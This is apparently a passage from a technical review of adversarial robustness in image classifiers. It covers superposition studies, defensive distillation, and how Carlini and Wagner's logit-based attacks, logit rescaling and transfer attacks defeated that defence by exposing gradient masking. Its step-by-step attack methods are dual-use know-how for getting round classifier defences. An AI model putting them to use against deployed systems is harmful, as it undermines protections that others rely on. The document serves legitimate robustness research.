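The effect of adversarial training is weaker evidence for the causal claim than it looks. Training against attacks could make a network discard fragile features, and superposition could then fall simply because the network has fewer features to store. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* argues that this is what happens. It first reproduced the reduction in toy models of the same size, at four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, a range chosen because the effect was consistent there. It then multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong, and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them faint. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 faint features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training discarded none at the two highest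 levels.

The attack in this test was large enough to overwrite the faint features completely. Its budget was 10% of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At 90% sparsity the budget was nearly 1, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features an attack can erase, but it does not test whether overlap alone makes a feature fragile.

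### Counting features in real networks

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations using only a few at a time from a large set of learned directions. Gorton and Lewis applied this method to ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and the others trained to resist L2 attacks of sizes up to 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as less superposition and said they could think of no other explanation. But activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap.

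They also counted how many autoencoder features were active at once in the last stage of the network. The average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 after a fast gradient sign attack and 351 after projected gradient descent. We would expect the last figure if a strong attack pushes many features at once, but it could also arise because the attack produces activations unlike any the autoencoder was trained on.

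Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share p of a layer's total activation, and from these shares an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ p log p).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

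On simple two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it reduced the number by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers increased as much as fourfold. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, a network should not become more robust while its superposition increases severalfold.

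The results on ResNet-18 are hard to reconcile, but the two groups used different image datasets and measured different things. Neither group measured overlap directly, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoder works. Bereska's group recommended using its count only for comparisons and said that the causal link has not yet been established.

### A formula for interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which they could predict the attack from the directions. The input consists of k groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input to m dimensions, h = Wx, and computes the score of class c as u_c·h. The researchers could recalculate the sums after any change to the input, and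 they counted an attack as successful only if the correct label had stayed the same.

To turn class s into class t, an attacker needs to raise the score of t relative to that of s. A change δ to the input raises this difference by

δ · Wᵀ(u_t − u_s).

For a given L2 length, the increase is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(u_t − u_s). Training also made the input directions of each class line up with the direction that reads its score. The best change to the inputs of any class c is therefore roughly proportional to

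u_c · (u_t − u_s).

Stevinson's group gives an example with three classes in two dimensions. Let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 then has the direction u₂ − u₁ = (−1, 1). If u₃ = (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with u₂ − u₁ is 0, and the attack does not change the inputs of class 3. If u₃ = (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, and the attack lowers the inputs of class 3 more than it changes those of class 1 or class 2, although class 3 is neither the starting class nor the target. The change looks arbitrary to someone who does not know the directions.

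Projected gradient descent found changes close to those the formula predicted. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random changes. This agreement does not show that superposition causes the weakness, because the formula is the gradient of a linear classifier's score difference, and a gradient attack should find that direction whether or not the classes overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

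Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. When m equalled k, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. A revised version of the paper compares robust accuracy at two widths, using an L2 budget of 0.2.

| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
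| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each step to the right also adds classes, which could make the task harder for other reasons. But the number of classes cannot explain the whole effect, since a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while one with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%. The first network also has more capacity, however, which could explain some of the difference.

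### Why attacks would transfer

If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the features overlap by the same amounts in both networks, so the best attack is also the same. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expected attacks to transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. Training tends to place features that often occur together where they interfere least, so they controlled the arrangement through correlations in the data.

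| Training data | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes linked in a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity column gives the correlation between the overlaps of two networks trained from different random starting weights, for six classes in two dimensions. With independent inputs, the networks learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet almost no attacks transferred between them. In this setting, transfer therefore requires the networks to arrange their useful features in the same way, whereas the account of Ilyas's group might suggest that learning the same features is enough.

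It is less clear how far this explains transfer between real networks. When Stevinson's group fine-tuned a network pretrained on millions of other photographs, its class directions were about evenly spaced, but their order varied from run to run. If the final layer's arrangement controlled transfer, attacks should rarely transfer between networks from different runs.

### Tests on image classifiers

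Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the altered pixels shifted each class score and compared this with the shift predicted from the overlaps in the final layer. They left out the original and target classes because the attack largely determines their values. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ budget of 2/255.

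| Width of narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With a narrow layer, interference predicted the pattern of the attack well, but part of this correlation is built in because the network computes every class score from the same few numbers. In two dimensions, any movement that favours the target over the original class must point within 90° of the predicted direction.

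The last column weakens the causal claim more. Widening the layer cut the average overlap between classes to a fifth, but accuracy under attack barely changed. With two dimensions, the attack changed the network's answer on about 80% of the images it had classified correctly, and with ten it did so on about 85%. Features could still overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment did not alter. Stevinson's group used these results to argue that vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with width.

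Strong weight decay can also produce the pattern, even without a narrow layer. In a vision transformer with 384 dimensions before the class scores, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6 under stronger weight decay, and the correlation with the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay reduces tilting in a linear classifier, but in a deep network it may also crowd the classes together.

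### Superposition and the other causes

Superposition is not necessary for adversarial examples. The linear classifiers that Goodfellow's group fooled have no hidden layer and therefore no superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it might be the main cause, but they accept that they could not test this in a real network because no known method directly changes a network's superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that the importance of this link in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

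The account can partly explain the evidence for non-robust features. Ilyas's group treated fragility as a property of a pattern in the data. In Stevinson's account, the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial examples because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features. The interference formula is consistent with this, since the best attack raises the target class's own inputs, whatever it does to those of unrelated classes. A second network could learn the target's real features from that part of the perturbation.

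In the toy models, superposition depends on how sparse the features are and how many dimensions can store them. Defensive distillation changes neither, because the student is the same size as its teacher and trains on the same images. If superposition is an important cause of adversarial examples, then to make the student more robust, soft labels would have to change which features it stores or how it arranges them.

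## Defensive distillation and its first results

Papernot's group wanted defensive distillation to keep existing network designs, reduce accuracy only slightly and not slow down the finished classifier. The procedure also doesn't require generating adversarial examples. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, called this its most appealing aspect and reasoned that a defence built without such examples is less likely to be tied to one kind of attack.

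### The procedure

1. Choose a temperature T, such as 20, and train a teacher at that temperature on the ordinary hard labels.
2. Use the teacher, still at temperature T, to produce a soft label for every training image.
3. Train a student with the same architecture to match these soft labels, using the same images and the same temperature.
4. Discard the teacher and deploy the student at temperature 1.

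The teacher trains at temperature T from the start, whereas Hinton's group raised the temperature of a finished teacher. The student learns only from the soft labels, without the hard-label term that helped Hinton's students. The defender has to train two networks, but the deployed one needs no more computation than an undistilled network.

### Soft labels and over-confidence

With a hard label, the training loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss keeps falling until q reaches 1, so training pushes the probability of every other class towards zero, even for an ambiguous image. Papernot's group argued that soft labels prevent this over-confident fitting. In their example, a teacher gives a badly written 7 a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being a 1, so the student's loss is −0.6 log q₇ − 0.4 log q₁.

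| Student's probabilities for 7 and 1 | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The hard label rewards growing confidence, while the soft label penalises any departure from the teacher's estimate. In general, if p is the teacher's vector of probabilities and q is the student's, the loss is

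H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p), the entropy of the teacher's label, is 0.67 in the example, and the student cannot change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. A perfect student therefore reproduces the teacher's outputs on every training image.

This weakens the case for the defence. If the student also matches the teacher between the training images, it has the same adversarial examples, and if it differs there, nothing in the loss moves its errors further from the images. Papernot's group recognised that ideal training would make the student reproduce the teacher. They attributed the student's better behaviour to imperfect optimisation and a finite training set, but neither explains why the student should be more robust.

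The finished student was also more confident than before, because it ran at temperature 1. The group measured confidence on the CIFAR-10 test set as the average probability of the network's answer, counting wrong answers as zero. It rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the student's accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, its correct answers must have had an average probability of more than 99%.

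### Temperature and sensitivity

Another argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output probability changes with each input value. Write the probability of class i as Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)/g, where g is the sum of exp(zₗ/T) over all classes l. By the quotient rule, its rate of change with input value xⱼ is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = [g · ∂exp(zᵢ/T)/∂xⱼ − exp(zᵢ/T) · ∂g/∂xⱼ] / g².

Differentiating exp(zᵢ/T) gives (1/T) · exp(zᵢ/T) · ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ, and every term of g behaves in the same way. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

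∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ).

Papernot's group concluded that raising T while the logits stay fixed makes every entry of the Jacobian smaller. This is true once T is large compared with the logits, but at lower temperatures raising T can make entries larger, because it also makes the probabilities more even. With two classes, the formula reduces to F₁F₂/T times the rate of change of the difference between the first and second logits. The table gives F₁F₂/T for two values of that difference.

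| Lead of the first logit | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.0025 |

For the more confident prediction, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 makes the output more than 400 times as sensitive.

A more serious problem is that the student runs at temperature 1. For a prediction with a lead of 1, returning from T = 100 to T = 1 raises the sensitivity from 0.0025 to 0.197, which undoes the whole reduction. The group's intuition was that training at a high temperature stores the lower sensitivity in the weights, which do not change when the temperature drops, but they said this needed further formal analysis. The formula does not support their intuition because it assumes fixed logits, and a network trained at temperature T can fit its labels by learning logits about T times larger.

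Changing the temperature rescales the logits but does not move the decision boundary, so for any fixed set of weights, an input misclassified at one temperature is misclassified at every temperature. A less sensitive output therefore does not mean that the input is further from the wrong class.

### The stability argument

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* also used learning theory to argue that a distilled network should generalise better. A learning method is stable if replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most a small amount that shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had proved that a stable method generalises if it also comes close to minimising the training loss.

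Papernot's group reasoned that, at a suitable temperature, two teachers whose training sets differ in one example produce almost the same soft labels. They took this to satisfy the stability condition and concluded that the student generalises well. They acknowledged that this was not a strict proof, because training a deep network is a non-convex problem and may not find the best solution.

Two teachers can produce similar soft labels even if they predict different classes. Suppose that, for the same image, one computes logits of 10 and 0 for two classes and the other computes 0 and 10. At T = 100, the first teacher's soft label is 52.5% and 47.5%, and the second's is the reverse. At T = 1, the first teacher assigns 99.995% to the first class, and the second assigns 99.995% to the second class. Similar labels at a high temperature therefore do not guarantee similar students at T = 1, and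 the stability condition applies to the finished model.

Even a complete proof would have applied only to the average loss on ordinary data, not to resistance to attack. The paper did not compare distillation with standard regularisation because, it stated, "adversarial examples are not a traditional overfitting problem".

### The saliency-map attack

Papernot's group trained two nine-layer networks, each with four convolutional layers, two pooling layers, two fully connected layers and a softmax layer. The smaller network, trained on MNIST, reached 99.51% accuracy on test images, and the larger one, trained on CIFAR-10, reached 80.95%.

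The group attacked these networks with a method that changes a few input values by a large amount, so the L0 norm is the natural measure of its changes. It works by building a saliency map, a ranking of how useful each change would be to the attacker:

1. For each pair of input values, calculate α, the rate at which the target class's output rises as both values increase, and β, the rate at which the sum of all the other outputs changes.
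2. Among pairs with a positive α and a negative β, pick the one with the largest −αβ.
3. Raise both values to a fixed high level. This was 1 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10, whose rescaled values ran from −2.22 to 2.62.
4. Repeat the process on the altered image until the network gives the target answer or the attack has changed 112 values.

For example, a pair with α = 0.3 and β = −0.2 scores 0.06, while a pair with α = 0.5 and β = −0.05 scores 0.025. The attack picks the first pair, although the second would raise the target's output faster. The limit of 112 is 14.3% of the values in an MNIST image and 3.6% of those in a CIFAR-10 image. The group chose this limit because people could notice larger changes.

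The original attack calculated α and β from the logits. Carlini and Wagner learned from the researchers who attacked the distilled networks that they had used the softmax probabilities instead. This changes how the attack chooses values, because probabilities add up to 1 and any increase in the target's probability equals the combined decrease in all the others. Then β = −α, the score becomes α², and the attack picks the pair that increases the target's probability fastest. If the probabilities barely respond to any input, the attack has very little to guide its choice.

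### Results at different temperatures

The group took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to alter every image so that the network would classify it as each of the nine wrong classes in turn, for a total of 900 attempts per network. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
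| T = 2 | 82.23% | 87.67% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, the attack reached only about four of the 900 MNIST targets and 46 of the CIFAR-10 targets. The paper's text gives a slightly lower success rate of 16.76% for CIFAR-10 at T = 20, but the trend is the same.

Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At a temperature of T = 20, accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits fell from 99.51% to 99.05%, while on CIFAR-10 it rose from 80.95% to 81.39%. No temperature reduced accuracy by more than 1.28 points on MNIST or 1.37 points on CIFAR-10. When Mądry's group later used adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about eight points, so a defence that stopped nearly every attack with almost no loss of accuracy would have been remarkable.

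Distillation at T = 1 barely helped on MNIST and made the CIFAR-10 network slightly easier to attack. This is evidence that soft labels alone did not provide the protection, though soft labels at T = 1 differ little from hard labels. Carlini and Wagner trained a CIFAR-10 network of the same design to a training loss of 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of 95% for the correct class.

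Papernot's group also trained the MNIST network with label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with 0.9 and gives every wrong class the same small value. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the protection came from the information in the teacher's probabilities about similarities between classes. But they did not train a network at a high temperature on hard labels, so they could not separate the effect of that information from that of temperature.

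Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks at high temperatures without a teacher. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at temperature 1, using 20 steps of untargeted projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% after training at T = 1, 91.09% at T = 30 and 94.29% at T = 100. Their adversarially trained network scored 42.63% at the usual temperature. However, they reported that the high-temperature networks had no robustness to targeted attacks, and they attributed the high scores to a weakness of the untargeted attack. The network and attack differ from those used in 2015, but the result shows that a high training temperature can make a standard attack fail without soft labels.

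### Smaller gradients and more changed features

Papernot's group measured the gradients their attack relied on, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average size of the gradient was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for only 8. After distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. The group described this as a reduction by factors of more than 10³⁰ and took it as a sign that the network had become smoother.

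The Jacobian argument does not predict such a large reduction. With two classes and fixed logits, raising T from 1 to 100 can reduce the gradient by at most a factor of 100. A very confident softmax is a more likely cause. At temperature 1, a logit lead of 70 multiplies the gradient by about 10⁻³⁰, even if the logits are steep and the boundary is close.

The group also estimated robustness by finding the smallest share of each test input's values that the attack had to change to reach any wrong class, then averaging these shares over the test set. The table gives the results without distillation and the highest values with it.

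| Data | No distillation | Distillation | Limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.55% | 14.08% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.39% | 2.57% | 3.6% |

On MNIST, this is an increase from about 12 pixels to 110, just below the limit of 112. Since the attack failed on almost every target, the higher figure probably reflects that limit more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Papernot's group did not test an attack designed for distilled networks. They argued that existing attacks were already approximately optimal for any model, and that it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of the defence. They acknowledged that other attacks, including L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method, might still work.

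### Further tests in 2016

Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method. They used the same MNIST network and attacked all 10,000 test images. With ε = 0.3, the attack fooled the undefended network 88.03% of the time. Its success rate fell as the distillation temperature rose, to below 1.5% at T = 100.

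This result extended the evidence to an attack that changes every pixel slightly, but smaller gradients alone cannot explain the result. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so making every entry 10³⁰ times smaller would produce the same altered image. The attack can fail if the entries become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which leaves those pixels unchanged, or if the signs no longer point towards a wrong class.

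Results on malware were weaker. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) applied defensive distillation to networks that detect malware. Distillation made the attack less successful, but around 40% of the altered programs still escaped detection, and the networks missed more unaltered malware. The paper suggested that the defence might need adapting to malware data, which are discrete and sparse.

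A replication, *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018), obtained much better results. The earlier networks had become much less accurate at a temperature of only 10, while the new ones still classified programs well at temperatures of 66 and 100. However, the replication gave gradient masking as the reason for the new networks' apparent resistance to adversarial examples.

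## Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation made a network's logits much larger. This stopped the attacks of the time from finding the network's adversarial examples, but moved those examples only slightly further from the original images. Carlini and Wagner showed this in two papers, published in July and August 2016.

### Larger logits and vanishing gradients

During training at temperature T, softmax divides the logits by T. To match a soft label that gives one class 99.3% and another 0.7%, the divided logits must differ by 5, so at T = 100 the original logits must differ by 500. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much.

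The deployed student runs at temperature 1, where nothing shrinks the logits again.

| Network | Logit gap | Softmax temperature | Probability of the other class | Stored as a 32-bit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Distilled, during training | 500 | 100 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Distilled, deployed | 500 | 1 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | 0 |

The smallest positive number that 32 bits can normally represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds 10⁻²¹⁷ to zero. The gradient then vanishes too. For the usual training loss, the rate of change with logit zᵢ is

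pᵢ − yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the ordinary network, these rates are −0.0067 for the correct class and 0.0067 for the other. In the deployed student they are 1 − 1 = 0 and 0 − 0 = 0. The gradient for each pixel is a weighted sum of these rates, so it is also zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

An attacker who can read the network can divide its logits by 100 before applying softmax. This returns the gap to 5 and restores the gradient. Rescaling does not change the network's predictions, so any image that fools the modified network also fools the deployed one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) shows that multiplying any classifier's logits by a large enough constant also stops an attack that follows the gradient of this loss.

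### Repairing the saliency-map attack

Papernot's group attacked distilled networks with a version of the saliency-map attack that used softmax probabilities, so this rounding made it fail. The original version uses logits and avoids the rounding, but it also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attributed this failure to the way the attack treats all changes in the logits as equally important. For example, it rejects a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 and another class's logit by 15, even if the other class remains far too unlikely to be predicted. They argued that larger logits make this flaw worse. But multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the score of every pair of pixels by 10,000, which leaves the ranking of the pairs unchanged. The distilled network's logits must therefore also differ in their proportions, which neither paper measured.

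In their July paper, Carlini and Wagner made three changes to the attack:

- They calculated its gradients from the softmax probabilities after dividing the logits by T.
- They scored each change by α − β instead of −αβ, where α is the effect on the target class and β the combined effect on all the others.
- They searched for one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which made the search hundreds of times faster.

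On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images, while the original attack had succeeded less than 1% of the time. The repaired attack changed an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.7% of the image by Carlini and Wagner's count. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so this difference does not show that distillation made the network more vulnerable to attack.

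### An attack on logit differences

The August paper introduced a stronger attack that needs no knowledge of the temperature. For an image x and a target class t, the L2 version looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where the first term keeps the change small and f measures how far the network is from answering t:

f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

If the correct class has a logit of 9, the target 2 and a third class 4, then f is 9 − 2 = 7. It falls to zero when the target's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the attack continues past this point. With κ = 0 the attack stops at the boundary, which gives the smallest change, while with κ = 20 it continues until the target's logit is 20 above the highest of the others.

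This objective avoids softmax. If distillation makes every logit 100 times larger, f also becomes 100 times larger, and making c 100 times smaller restores the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the optimiser hardly changes the image and never reaches the target, but if c is too large, it moves towards the target too quickly and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a form of binary search to find the smallest c that worked for each image. In their comparison of objectives, they ran 20 rounds of search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps per round.

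Searching for adversarial examples by gradient descent is much harder when the objective uses probabilities instead of logits, even on an ordinary network. When Carlini and Wagner replaced the logits in their attack's objective with probabilities, success against random target classes on undistilled MNIST networks fell from 100% to 44%. For one probability-based objective they examined, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The attack multiplies the objective by a constant c to weight it against the size of the change to the image, so a value of c large enough to start the search was roughly 500,000 times too large by the end.

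The attack also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after each step can disrupt an optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel of the altered image as

½(tanh(w) + 1)

and let the optimiser change w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel: 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02. Afterwards they rounded each value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store and, where rounding spoiled the attack, adjusted single pixels until it worked again.

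They built the attacks for the other two norms from the same parts. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, and permanently restores that pixel to its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. A direct L∞ attack works poorly because the norm penalises only the largest change, so the optimiser swings back and forth between two pixels. Their version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes stay below it.

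### How much further away the adversarial examples were

Carlini and Wagner ran the three attacks on networks with the same design as those Papernot's group had used, with and without distillation at T = 100. Every attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Data | Norm | No distillation | Distillation | Increase |
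|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This conclusion fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results, where the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled.

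Even so, the increase on CIFAR-10 offers little protection. An L2 change of 0.60 spread over 3,072 values typically shifts each value by less than three levels on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with one and a half levels without distillation, and people would notice neither change. The average L∞ change rose from about 3/255 to 6/255, still below the 8/255 limit at which the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group kept 45.8% accuracy.

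These distances are upper limits, and the attack might have searched less efficiently on distilled networks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) provides a check with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answer, so vanishing gradients cannot affect it. The attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary, moving closer to the original image whenever the answer stays wrong. On 1,000 images from each dataset, the median L2 distance to any wrong class rose with distillation from about 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore seems to have moved the boundary away from the images, by roughly 8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10.

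### Temperature and transfer

Papernot's group had found that higher temperatures steadily reduced the attack's success. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on MNIST with temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack again became much less successful as the temperature rose, but the average distance that their L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). The small increase in distance on MNIST would therefore have to come from the second round of training or from chance differences between networks. They did not report the same test on CIFAR-10, where distillation had a larger effect.

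An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relying on them to transfer to the distilled one. An example that barely crosses the first network's boundary often fails on the second, so Carlini and Wagner used κ to push examples well past it. They trained two ordinary networks on separate halves of MNIST. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20, where the first network assigns the target class almost 500 million times the probability of any other class.

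When the second network was distilled, nearly all the examples still transferred, but only at κ = 40. Larger logits don't explain this difference, because κ applies to the undistilled network on which the examples are generated. The difference fits the finding that adversarial examples for distilled networks are slightly further from the original inputs.

Some of the researchers who had proposed the defence reached a similar result. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and others, assumes that the attacker can see only the labels a network gives. The researchers distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, and trained substitute networks on their labels. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to the distilled networks, but the adversarial examples it produced from the substitutes fooled the distilled networks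 at every temperature. The researchers therefore classed defensive distillation as gradient masking.

### The gradient-sign puzzle

The fast gradient sign method fails on a distilled network because the gradients round to zero, so dividing the logits by T should make it work again. Carlini and Wagner reported that distillation remained effective even after this change, and said they could not explain why. They cited the July 2016 tests by Papernot and McDaniel, who do not mention dividing the logits in their report.

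Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, examined the altered images themselves. They distilled networks at T = 50 on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. On MNIST and notMNIST, the attack usually returned the original image unchanged, so its output fooled no network. On altered images made for other networks, the distilled networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

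They then tried the targeted form of the attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

This single step worked about as well on distilled networks as on others. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explained the difference with the formula pᵢ − yᵢ. In a targeted attack, yᵢ is 1 for the target class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the target 0, the rate of change is 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct logit and 0 − 1 = −1 for the target logit, so neither rounds to zero. The attack then follows the gradient of the correct logit minus the target logit. Carlini and Wagner's objective follows the same gradient when the correct class has the highest logit, so a much simpler attack can get past the defence for the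 same reason.

Katzir and Elovici also tested a network that distinguished only two kinds of digit, distilled at T = 30. The untargeted attack failed and the targeted one succeeded. With two classes, moving away from one means moving towards the other, so in exact arithmetic both attacks would produce the same altered image. The difference must come from rounding. The targeted attack's success also undermines their claim that distillation gives complete protection against untargeted attacks, because an attacker who would accept any wrong answer can choose a target.

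Rounding explains why the ordinary attack fails, but not why it would still fail with divided logits. Xuan and colleagues later observed that in networks trained at high temperatures, an image's internal representation is about equally far from every wrong class, so an untargeted gradient points towards all of them at once. This might explain the remaining failure, because dividing the logits would not change it. But they did not test the attack with divided logits, so the failure is only partly explained.

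### Large logits without a teacher

If large logits provide the apparent protection, the teacher should be unnecessary. Katzir and Elovici trained a single network at a high temperature on ordinary hard labels, then ran it at temperature 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched defensive distillation in both accuracy and resistance to attack. The original work did not include this comparison. The result contradicts the idea that the protection came from information in the soft labels about similarities between classes.

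In 2025, Xuan and colleagues obtained high scores without a teacher, but those scores also depended on the attack used. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training temperature | Projected gradient descent | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 94.3% | 37.3% |
| Vision transformer | 1 | 0% | 31.7% |
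| Vision transformer | 100 | 97.9% | 38.3% |

Training a network at temperature 100 and then running it at temperature 1 makes the gradients vanish. This undermines the argument by Xuan's group that the attacks had full access to the gradients because they ran at temperature 1. The remaining gains in the last column are also uncertain because this version of Carlini and Wagner's attack was far from the strongest possible. It left 19.2% accuracy on a network whose accuracy projected gradient descent reduced to zero.

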